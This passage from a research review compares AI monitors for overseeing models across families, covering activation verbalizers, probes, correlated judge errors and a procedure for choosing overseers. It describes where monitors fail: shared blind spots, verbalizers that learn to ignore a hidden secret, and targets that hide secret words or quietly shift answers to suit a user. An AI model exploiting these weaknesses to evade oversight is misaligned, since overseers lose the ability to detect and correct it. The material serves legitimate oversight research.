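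Part of the gain may come from how the projection was trained. Li and colleagues trained both the 70B model and the projection with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns only small, low-rank changes to them. A random matrix with 4,096 inputs and 8,192 outputs stays mostly random after a low-rank change, so the explainer that started with one may have been unable to learn a good translation. Qwen also started from a random projection, but Li and colleagues trained every entry of that projection, and Qwen reached 21.1 on full activations. The pre-trained projection had also been trained on activations from web text, the same source as the test. A fairer control would pre-train the projection on shuffled pairs of activations and then train every entry in both versions.

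Even so, the experiment makes it likely that alignment itself helps the explainer and isn't just a sign that the two models share a family. Li and colleagues created this alignment by fitting a translation, so the benefit came from the translation, not from the models' raw similarity. If the effect is general, the error of a fitted linear translation on new text should predict performance better than a dot product does, but they did not compare the two as predictors.

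Similarity may also forecast how much training a monitor will need. With 1,024 training features per layer (0.8% of the full set), Llama's copy had a judged score of about 54, which was 71% of its final score. Qwen scored about 25, which was 35% of its final score. The gap between them was almost 30 points, compared with 6 points after training on the full set.

More training did not close the gap on unfamiliar inputs. Qwen's judged score was 92% of the copy's on features, but only 42% on full activations and 38% on differences. On full activations, both Qwen and the 70B model did worse than looking up the most similar training feature and repeating its description. They also did worse than SelfIE, though SelfIE was scored on the best of five attempts. A developer who tested these monitors only on inputs like their training data would have greatly overestimated their performance.

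### One monitor for many targets

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports more favourable results for reading across model families. It trains a separate adapter for each target and layer in two stages. The first stage keeps the monitor frozen and trains the adapter to turn one activation into a sequence of vectors from which the monitor can reproduce the target's text up to that point. This stage uses about 469,000 texts of at most 64 tokens. The second stage trains both the adapter and LoRA weights added to the monitor on about 950,000 questions and answers about such texts.

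The adapter is much more flexible than a linear projection. It spreads the activation over several vectors, then extracts information from them using attention with a set of learned queries. The standard version has 241 million trainable parameters, compared with about 17 million for a single matrix between two models of width 4,096.

The test has 1,500 questions that ask for a classification, a fact or the gist of the text. The table gives BERTScore, which measures how close the words of the monitor's answer are in meaning to those of a reference answer. Higher scores are better, and untrained methods such as SelfIE scored below zero.

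| Target | Monitor | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.323 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | 0.388 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 0.344 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | 0.354 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-4B | 0.355 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | Qwen3-4B | 0.377 |

Llama's own copy beat Qwen3-4B by only 0.010, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.020. When the target was Gemma-3-4B, its own copy and Qwen3-4B were statistically indistinguishable. Qwen3-14B did better than Llama's own copy, so a larger model can make up for coming from another family. But Qwen3-8B scored no higher than Qwen3-4B on this measure, so greater size did not always help.

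Qwen3-4B also scored higher on all four foreign targets than on itself. The targets differ in how much their activations reveal, so this does not show that a monitor reads dissimilar models better. Yi-1.5-34B, for example, might be easier for any monitor to read. A researcher would have to train other monitors to read Qwen3-4B to find out whether it is its own best monitor.

The difference between the two monitors was larger on factual questions than in the averages. On those questions, the BERTScore for Llama's activations was 0.421 with Llama's copy and 0.402 with Qwen3-4B. The scores were almost equal on classification (0.356 and 0.353) and gist (0.317 and 0.319). The factual questions are the better test. After training, a monitor that received no activation did poorly on them but fairly well on classification, apparently because it had learned what the answers usually look like.

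Neither kind of monitor was precise. On 50 sampled factual questions, two judge models rated the topic at least partly right in 64% to 70% of answers, but the details in only 24% to 30%. When asked for the gist of a news report about Syria withdrawing security forces from parts of Lebanon, the verbalizer described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp. If a monitor misses most details even when reading a copy of itself, a small gap between monitors is weak evidence that they read equally well.

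Training a copy of a 12-billion-parameter target to read the original took 33.6 processor-hours for one pass through the training data of both stages. A 4B monitor took 14.3 hours, and the validation loss rose only from 1.600 to 1.659. The smaller monitor takes less time because the target's activations are stored in advance, so the large model does not have to stay in memory during training. A developer can reduce compute further by keeping the monitor's LoRA weights from an earlier target and training only a new adapter. With LoRA weights trained to read Qwen, Qwen3-4B's BERTScore on Llama fell from 0.369 to 0.346. With weights trained to read Llama, its score on itself was 0.347, about the same as before.

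### Does adapter training make similarity irrelevant?

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. On inputs of the same kind as the training data, both found that another model did nearly as well as the target's own copy. With a pre-trained projection, Li and colleagues' 70B model scored 74.1 on held-out features, compared with 76.2 for the target's own copy. Qwen3-4B came similarly close to Llama's own copy in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. Li and colleagues' large gaps appeared on unfamiliar kinds of input, which *Universal Activation Verbalizer* did not test.

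A well-trained adapter therefore seems to remove most of the disadvantage of a dissimilar monitor on familiar inputs. We don't yet know whether it also does so on unfamiliar inputs, which are mostly what an auditor looking for hidden behaviour will have. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* also reports no similarity scores, so we can't tell from it whether the remaining differences between monitors are related to similarity. A better test would train the same kind of adapter for several monitors of equal size, all reading the same target, and withhold one kind of activation from training.

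### Right answers that don't come from reading

A verbalizer can answer correctly by reconstructing the target's text from the activation and then interpreting that text, a process called text inversion. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tests Karvonen and colleagues' published verbalizers for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and points out that about 600,000 of the million training examples involve identifying nearby words, which is direct practice at text inversion. Removing these examples would probably worsen the verbalizers' results. When Karvonen and colleagues held the total at 400,000 examples, giving 60% of them to this task improved most of their results.

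The MATS researchers designed three tests in which nearby text could not supply the answer:

- The target received an arithmetic problem, and the verbalizer had to predict the target's answer before the target wrote it. It gave the same few numbers, usually 10 or 12, whatever the problem.
- The target changed its answer to suit a user's stated preference, without mentioning the preference in its reasoning. The verbalizer separated these cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of at most 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but on its own training data.
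- The target worked on a puzzle that was either complete or missing a key fact, and the verbalizer read activations from identical wording in both cases. It gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and never identified what was missing.

These verbalizers were trained copies of their targets, so even the greatest possible similarity did not make them good readers. They did better on tasks closer to their training, such as choosing among four plausible reasons why the target was about to change course. They were right 66% of the time on 15 such questions, compared with 47% for a language model that was given only the text.

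Text inversion makes it harder to interpret comparisons between monitors. The first training stage in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* is text inversion by design, and all the test questions are about the target's input. The similar scores of Llama's copy and Qwen3-4B therefore show that both can recover roughly what the text was about, but not that both could read an intention the text never mentions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that reading activations can outperform reading the transcript only on information that is in the activations but not in the text, such as a secret that fine-tuning put into the weights.

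*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for information of this kind. One test asks for the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. To check that ordinary questioning doesn't reveal the answer, the researchers ask Qwen3-8B for it directly in 32 phrasings, giving it either the essay or the autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight activations.

The verbalizer's own weights may also already contain the answer. The MATS researchers asked Qwen verbalizers about politically censored topics on which Qwen models give false answers. When given no activations, the verbalizers answered about as well or better. They had started as copies of Qwen, and their weights contained the censored facts.

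Similar models tend to know similar things, so similarity could correlate with performance even if no monitor read the activations. Li and colleagues' data show a sign of this in their test on overwritten activations, where the explainer also sees the text. Qwen3-8B predicted its own output exactly in 64.0% of cases with the activation and 59.9% without it. Llama-3.1-8B did so for Qwen's output in only 54.1% of cases, even with the activation. When Llama was the target, it scored 45.2% as its own explainer without the activation, again better than Qwen did with it. Much of a model's advantage in explaining itself on this task therefore comes from behaving like the target rather than from reading the activations better.

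Running each monitor without activations would separate the two sources of success, so researchers could compare how much each monitor gains from the activations instead of comparing raw scores. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the MATS study, recommends making this check standard, along with tasks that rule out text inversion.

### When closer training makes a worse reader

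Training a verbalizer on activations that closely resemble those it will read can make it worse at reading them. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained verbalizers from the same Qwen3-8B weights on the same tasks, varying only the model that supplied the training activations.

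For targets trained only on the hinting game, a verbalizer trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word in 94% of cases. Verbalizers trained on a model that hid a different word did so in 71% of cases, and verbalizers trained on a model that hid the same word did so in 35%. The differences were smaller for targets that had also learned to refuse direct questions about the word.

The blind spot was specific to the word hidden by the model each verbalizer was trained on. When one target hid both "leaf" and "moon", verbalizers trained on a "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and those trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. A probe could still detect the missing word inside the verbalizer, so the information was present but did not reach the answer. Removing the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability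 more than removing the changes to other layers.

The verbalizer probably learned to ignore the secret word because the word left a trace in almost all the training activations but was hardly ever the right answer. With one base model and five words, it is too early to say how general the effect is. But a developer who is suspicious of a fine-tuned model has reason to use a verbalizer trained on the original version, even though one trained on the fine-tuned model would have a higher similarity score.

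### Reusing a verbalizer on fine-tuned models

Reuse also saves money. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that training a new verbalizer for each fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured what reuse costs in accuracy, using published autoencoders for four models. They applied each one to 20 versions of its model that hid a secret word, and calculated the fraction of variance that the reconstruction explains:

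FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / σ²,

where σ² measures how much the original model's activations vary across neutral prompts. They also calculated an activation shift, the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original activations for the same prompt and position, divided by σ². A shift of 0 means that fine-tuning changed nothing. A shift of 1 means that it moved the activation about as far as neutral prompts typically vary. Versions of one model share axes, so the shift is a reasonable measure of dissimilarity within a lineage.

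The table gives the median shift and the average change in FVE, for prompts about the secret-word game and for neutral prompts.

| Target | Shift, game | FVE change, game | Shift, neutral | FVE change, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | 0.088 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | 0.097 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | 0.101 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | 0.177 | −0.075 |

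Models that shifted less generally kept more of their FVE. The rank correlation is 0.8 for both kinds of prompt, but with four models a correlation at least this high again has a 1 in 6 chance of arising at random. The size of the loss was harder to predict. Llama lost about 0.28 of FVE per unit of shift, while the other models lost at most 0.10, so a developer could not apply one model's safe limit to another. Llama's autoencoder also started from a higher FVE, and after the loss it still did about as well as Qwen's did on the original Qwen model.

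Heavy further training of a model can make its existing autoencoder useless. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B could not usefully reconstruct the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model of the same lineage trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. A light fine-tune that only made Qwen's tone more conversational caused no significant change. Developers therefore can't tell from lineage alone whether reuse is safe, and measuring the shift first is a precaution that takes little effort.

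Reconstruction quality poorly predicted what an auditor would learn from the autoencoders' descriptions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also had the autoencoders describe the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on neutral prompts, and counted how often the descriptions named the secret word. Gemma-3-12B's autoencoder named it least often, although its FVE had hardly changed, while Llama's named it more often despite losing the most FVE.

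Further training on such differences from six fine-tuned models, with a bonus for naming the secret word, then raised the success rate on seven other fine-tuned versions of Qwen from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. No similarity score between the original and fine-tuned models could have forecast Qwen's improvement, because its verbalizer was reading the same activations before and after the training.

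## Does similarity help or harm a monitor that judges text and behaviour?

Similarity also matters when a monitor reads only what the target writes. A monitor that resembles its target may make the same mistakes and so fail to notice them, but it may also be better at predicting what the target will do.

### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose a target and a monitor both answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on 10% of them. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the target's answer differs from its own. If both models have the error rate e, and ρ is the correlation between their errors across questions, the chance that the monitor is wrong on a question the target got wrong is

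e + ρ(1 − e).

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the monitor is wrong on 10% of the target's mistakes. If ρ is 0.5, it is wrong on 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 55% of them. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 810 | 855 |
| Only the target wrong (mistake caught) | 90 | 45 |
| Only the monitor wrong (false alarm) | 90 | 45 |
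| Both models wrong (mistake missed) | 10 | 55 |

A developer could easily overlook the difference, because in both columns the monitor is 90% accurate and half of its alarms are correct. The correlated monitor also raises half as many false alarms, which might make it look like the better choice. The developer would find the problem only by checking the monitor against known mistakes by the target.

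The same correlation helps a monitor predict the target's answers. If the monitor uses its own answers as predictions, it is right on 820 questions when errors are independent and on 910 when the correlation is 0.5.

### CAPA, a measure of shared mistakes

Accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. On multiple-choice questions, let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and k the number of options. Then

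observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o),

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1),

CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as two independent models of the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1. In the yes-or-no example, if the models are certain of every answer, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The correlated models agree on 0.91 of the questions, so their CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, the same as the correlation of their errors.

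With more than two options, CAPA also depends on which wrong options the models choose. Suppose the questions have four options and the models are both wrong on 5.5% of them, as before. CAPA is 0.52 if they always choose the same wrong option as each other, and 0.32 if they choose among the wrong options at random. This matters for oversight because a monitor that chooses a different wrong option from the target still disagrees with it and raises an alarm.

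Because CAPA uses probabilities, a low score can reflect low confidence instead of different mistakes. For example, if two identical models assign probability 0.7 to the correct answer on every two-option question, their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.58, so their CAPA is 0. Unlike CKA, CAPA requires questions with known answers, but it works on models whose activations are unavailable.

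### Do judges favour models like themselves?

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice answers and had nine judge models mark the open-ended answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models with which it had higher CAPA, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

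A judge can favour similar models without any preference for them, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used each judge's own multiple-choice answers as the answer key, so writing style could not affect the marks. The judges still overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or with the same architecture.

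Familiar wording also seems to have an effect. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families choose between pairs of answers written by other models. They measured bias by comparing different judges' support for the same answers. The Qwen judge's average support for Qwen answers was 62.0%, compared with 54.4% for the other judges. The Yi judge's average support for Yi answers was 49.7%, compared with 42.1% for the other judges, so both judges had a bias of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Testing whether each judge preferred its own family's answers to other answers would have given a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, but that test mostly measures which family writes better.

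The judges also predicted text from their own family more easily, assigning its tokens a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, which suggests that familiarity explains much of the effect but does not prove that familiarity causes it. The order of the answers mattered more than family. Swapping the order changed the judges' choice in 55% of comparisons.

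Other evidence on favouritism is mixed. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that judges scoring answers against a rubric showed no significant preference for their own model family after controlling for quality and difficulty. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer changed this bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names would not solve the problem.

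### Checking and correcting another model's work

A judge can favour similar models and still be useful if it catches enough mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures this usefulness as verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. In the yes-or-no example, the independent monitor accepts 820 answers, of which 810 are right, so its gain is 8.8 percentage points. The correlated monitor accepts 910, of which 855 are right, so its gain is 4.0 points.

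Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that gains from verification were largest when the verifier came from a different family than the model that solved the problem, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. They also measured how similar two models' written solutions were, using the cosine between text embeddings. In a subset of 12 models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across families. This could partly be because strong models tend to write similar solutions, and their mistakes may be harder for any verifier to spot.

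Self-checking may also bring little benefit because the model has already checked its work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek reasoning models' solutions, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers again, but they were good at checking other families' answers.

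A copy of the target can be a good monitor for some tasks if it judges the target's output in a fresh context, even though the two have the same weights. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate code they had just written. When the code appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied, the ratings separated working from failing code with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the code in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it rated the code in the same response that produced it. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias.

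Differences between models also help when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained student models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisor models with 1 to 3 billion, across 12 pairs and 15 tasks. Training raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. Students improved more when their CAPA with the supervisor was lower, with a correlation of −0.85. Most of this relationship reflects the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, and controlling for that gap reduced the correlation to −0.35.

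The students used their own knowledge and also learned things that only their supervisors knew. They correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the student would have got wrong even after training on correct labels. A supervisor with the same gaps in its knowledge as the student could not have taught it those answers.

### Mistakes become more alike as models improve

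Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. More accurate models may be more confident, and confidence alone can raise CAPA, but the trend also appeared with other similarity measures.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern without using probabilities. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but this does not explain why agreement rises with accuracy. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes about 2 points more often than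 other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than average pairs. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company or an architecture mattered more, adding about 7 and 8 points respectively, compared with 5 for accuracy.

Studies of judge models in 2026 found similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The test had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The models were particularly prone to labelling pairs as contradictions when most people did not. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language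 models and specialized decision models, and the correlation persisted in each vendor's more expensive models.

The most recent models tested are GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), they chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for judges. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, if one were the target and another the monitor, the monitor would be wrong on about 60% of the target's mistakes. With three Gemini models added, the correlation was 0.42 between developers and 0.40 within the Gemini family, so choosing a different developer did not reduce the correlation.

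Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the test. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and each judge independently makes mistakes on 5% of the pairs. Each judge would appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues added wrong labels at random and found that the correlation hardly changed, but they reported this for open-weight judges that erred on more than a third of the pairs. Wrong labels make up a much larger share of a highly accurate judge's apparent errors.

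Errors by the frontier models and by small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. This does not make a small model a better monitor, because a low error correlation helps little unless the monitor is also accurate. A small model with 66% accuracy would miss about 45% of a frontier model's mistakes, while another frontier model would miss 60%. But the small model would also wrongly object to about 33% of the frontier model's correct choices, compared with 3% to 4% for another frontier model. Even tossing a coin would miss fewer of the mistakes (50%) than another frontier model would.

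Being from the same family had no consistent effect among the open-weight judges either. Same-family pairs had less correlated errors than other pairs on RewardBench, but more correlated errors on a second dataset.

### Where similarity helps

The best evidence that similarity can help comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and for explanations of those decisions. A second model then predicted what the first would decide in a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

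gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by another family's model that had reached the same decision. The table shows the gains for the top three models in each family.

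| Target's family | Own explanation | Explanation from another family | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of this advantage may come from the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which an outside explainer does not see. The Gemma models, which do not write such reasoning, had the smallest advantage. The experiment did not include explanations by other models from the target's own family, so it does not show whether explanations improve gradually with similarity. The gaps between families were sometimes much larger in activation-based explanation, which is a different task.

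Even a model's own explanations can mislead, and in 5% to 15% of cases they led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. A monitor that relied on this explanation would have expected GPT-5.2 not to swerve when the men and women changed places, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

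Potter and colleagues' study comes closest to testing whether similar activations help one model understand another's text. They had 23 models play games in pairs and compared the results with each pair's CKA. In one game, a model chose a secret word and gave its partner a one-word hint to guess it from. The number of correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least to the most similar pairs. Similar pairs also earned more in two games about sharing money. In creative writing tasks, they produced less varied work, with no clear difference in quality.

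CKA still predicted cooperation after Potter and colleagues controlled for model family, tokenizer, size and whether a model was playing against a copy of itself. CKA had the largest effect of the five predictors, but it was small, at 0.06 standard deviations over the full range of similarity. Some of that standard deviation probably reflects differences between the games, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Similarity in the first third of the layers predicted the results best, so similar word associations may matter more than similar reasoning.

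A monitor that is good at guessing a partner's word from a hint in these games may also be good at working out what a target means. But models that cooperate more easily might also be less willing to report each other. The games did not test this, and none required a model to find a mistake.

### Can CKA stand in for shared mistakes?

Nobody seems to have measured whether pairs of language models with more similar activations also share more mistakes. A developer choosing a monitor would need to know this, because selecting for high CKA might favour monitors that miss the target's errors. Goel and colleagues note an argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, but they did not compare activations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) found little work on the broader question of how similarity of activations relates to similarity of outputs.

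Usama and Chang come closest, but they compare groups of problems instead of pairs of models. Average CKA between two models was 0.906 on problems where they gave the same answer and 0.951 where they differed. It was 0.897 where both were right and 0.959 where both were wrong. Usama and Chang conclude that choosing models with a low CKA does little to reduce shared errors, but their results do not establish this. CKA could be higher on hard problems for every pair of models while the most similar pairs still shared the most mistakes. The groups also contained different numbers of problems, and raw CKA tends to be higher when it is computed on fewer problems.

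Other evidence suggests that models with similar activations tend somewhat to have similar outputs. Klabunde and colleagues found a moderate relationship between the two in language models that differed only in their random seeds. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports a high correlation in vision models between CKA and agreement on which of three images is the odd one out. But the models' choices in that test come directly from distances between their activations, so the two measures are bound to be related. Neither study separates shared mistakes from shared correct answers.

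CKA and shared mistakes could rise together because models from the same family often have more similar activations and, in Kim and colleagues' data, make more similar mistakes. Accuracy could weaken this relationship, since two accurate models from different developers can share many mistakes even though their CKA may not be high.

Testing this would take little computation. Potter and colleagues' 23 models form 253 pairs of different models, and running each model once on a set of multiple-choice questions would provide the activations for CKA and the answers for CAPA. The analysis would have to control for accuracy and family, which is hard with only 23 models. Outside researchers can measure shared mistakes but not CKA for closed models such as GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, because they can't see the activations.

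## How should an overseer be chosen across model families?

The evidence supports a seven-step procedure. It starts with access to the target's activations, because outsiders often have none. Each step rests on separate experiments, none of which tested the whole procedure.

### 1. Find out what access is available

An overseer can read a target's activations only if someone runs the target and records them. To train a copy of the target as a verbalizer, the overseer must also be able to change the copy's weights. A monitor from another family can train on stored activations, so a developer could share those without sharing the weights. Sharing activations could still disclose some of the text, because an adapter like those in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* can partly recover it.

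A developer's own staff can arrange all of this, but outsiders usually cannot. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, third-party evaluations have mostly tested models through external interfaces, which give a monitor only text. Leading laboratories began to let assessors inside in late 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organizations, and their access differs:

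- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models, according to the OpenAI text quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR, a nonprofit evaluator, can sample checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and inspect records of their behaviour.
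- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It gets selected models and checkpoints.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought, and selected evaluations and transcripts. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* do not mention activations, and OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests.

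Researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the employee-level access OpenAI promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Anthropic has gone further by giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). That access could include activations, but a month earlier Anthropic had noted that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

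Assessors may also be unable to publish what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An assessor who plans to rely on activation readings should therefore agree with the developer in advance that at least the monitor's test scores can be published. An overseer without access to activations can still compare text-only monitors and measure their shared errors.

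### 2. Include the target's copy and its close relatives

A copy of the target is the natural baseline because it needs no translation to read the target's activations. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the copy did far better than Qwen3-8B on unfamiliar kinds of activation. If the target was fine-tuned, its original version is also worth testing, because Bersia and Gaintseva found that verbalizers can learn to ignore a secret that is present throughout their training activations.

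Choosing a related model as overseer matters more when it has to follow the target through training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late for some of the most severe risks, which may arise while a company is using a model internally. Training a new monitor for every checkpoint would be expensive, so it helps to know how much each kind of training changes the activations. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared models' activations with those of their base models on the same prompts. The cosine similarity was at least 0.9998 for checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning and 0.79 to 0.96 for distilled models. A monitor may therefore need little adjustment between neighbouring checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run, although the much larger runs at frontier laboratories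 could change the activations more.

### 3. Use similarity only to make a shortlist

Representational similarity is worth measuring because it takes little compute, but the evidence is too weak to justify choosing an overseer by similarity alone. CKA did not reliably predict which of Bakker and Louizos's probes would transfer, and the strong relationship Li and colleagues found is based on only four explainers. Similarity can sensibly be used to decide which candidates to train first. There is no established cut-off, so the length of the shortlist has to depend on the overseer's budget.

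The similarity score should be computed on texts like those the monitor will read, with the first token left out and a correction for chance. Debiased CKA and the neighbour score can rank candidates differently, so a candidate that scores well on either should be shortlisted. The shortlist should also include a capable model from another family, whatever its score. Otherwise it may contain only models from the target's family, with no independent model to compare them with.

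Similarity can also narrow the choice of layers, with the same caution. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested a copy of Qwen3-4B on activations from six depths of the original model. The answers generally improved from the early to the middle layers and were best around the middle-to-late layers. Because the monitor and target were the same model, differences between models cannot explain this pattern. An overseer should try a middle layer and a later one even if similarity peaks near the start.

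### 4. Train each reader and test it on unfamiliar cases

A transferred probe works for a property that the overseer can define in advance and label on another model, and source calibration can help choose which model supplies the probe. Open-ended questions need a verbalizer, usually with an adapter. One training run per candidate may be enough for a first comparison. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, validation loss varied by only about 0.001 across five repeats of the second training stage, but changed by 0.059 between a 12B monitor and a 4B one.

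The choice of test cases is likely to matter more than the random seed. A verbalizer trained only on classification and summaries got a BERTScore of 0.143 on factual questions, while one trained on those tasks and factual questions got 0.361. Training the first verbalizer on factual questions afterwards raised its factual score to 0.366 but lowered its score on the original tasks from 0.314 to 0.195. An overseer who adds a new question type should therefore retrain on the old and new types together, then repeat the earlier tests.

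Probes can lose as much performance when the kind of text changes. With a calibrated choice of source, Bakker and Louizos's probes had an AUROC of 0.836 on another model's Toxic-chat responses when trained on Toxic-chat, but only 0.651 when trained on BeaverTails. Both datasets are about unsafe responses, so a deception monitor could lose at least as much between a laboratory test and real use. The test set should include at least one task and one source of text that no candidate saw in training.

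### 5. Check what the activations add

A monitor can score well without reading the target's activations, so each candidate should also be run without them, and the candidates compared by how much the activations raise their scores. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* includes a further control in which the monitor is trained on activations from the wrong texts, so that it can learn the format of the task but nothing about a particular text.

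The other comparison is with a good language model that reads the target's full transcript, including any chain of thought. Tsatsos cites a study by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Simple word-count classifiers performed as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of text. If a text-only reader matches the activation reader on realistic cases, the overseer can use the text-only reader and does not need access to the target's internals.

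The comparison should also include cases where the transcript omits the answer, since those are the reason for reading activations. All candidates should answer the same questions, because comparing them question by question removes much of the noise from differences in question difficulty.

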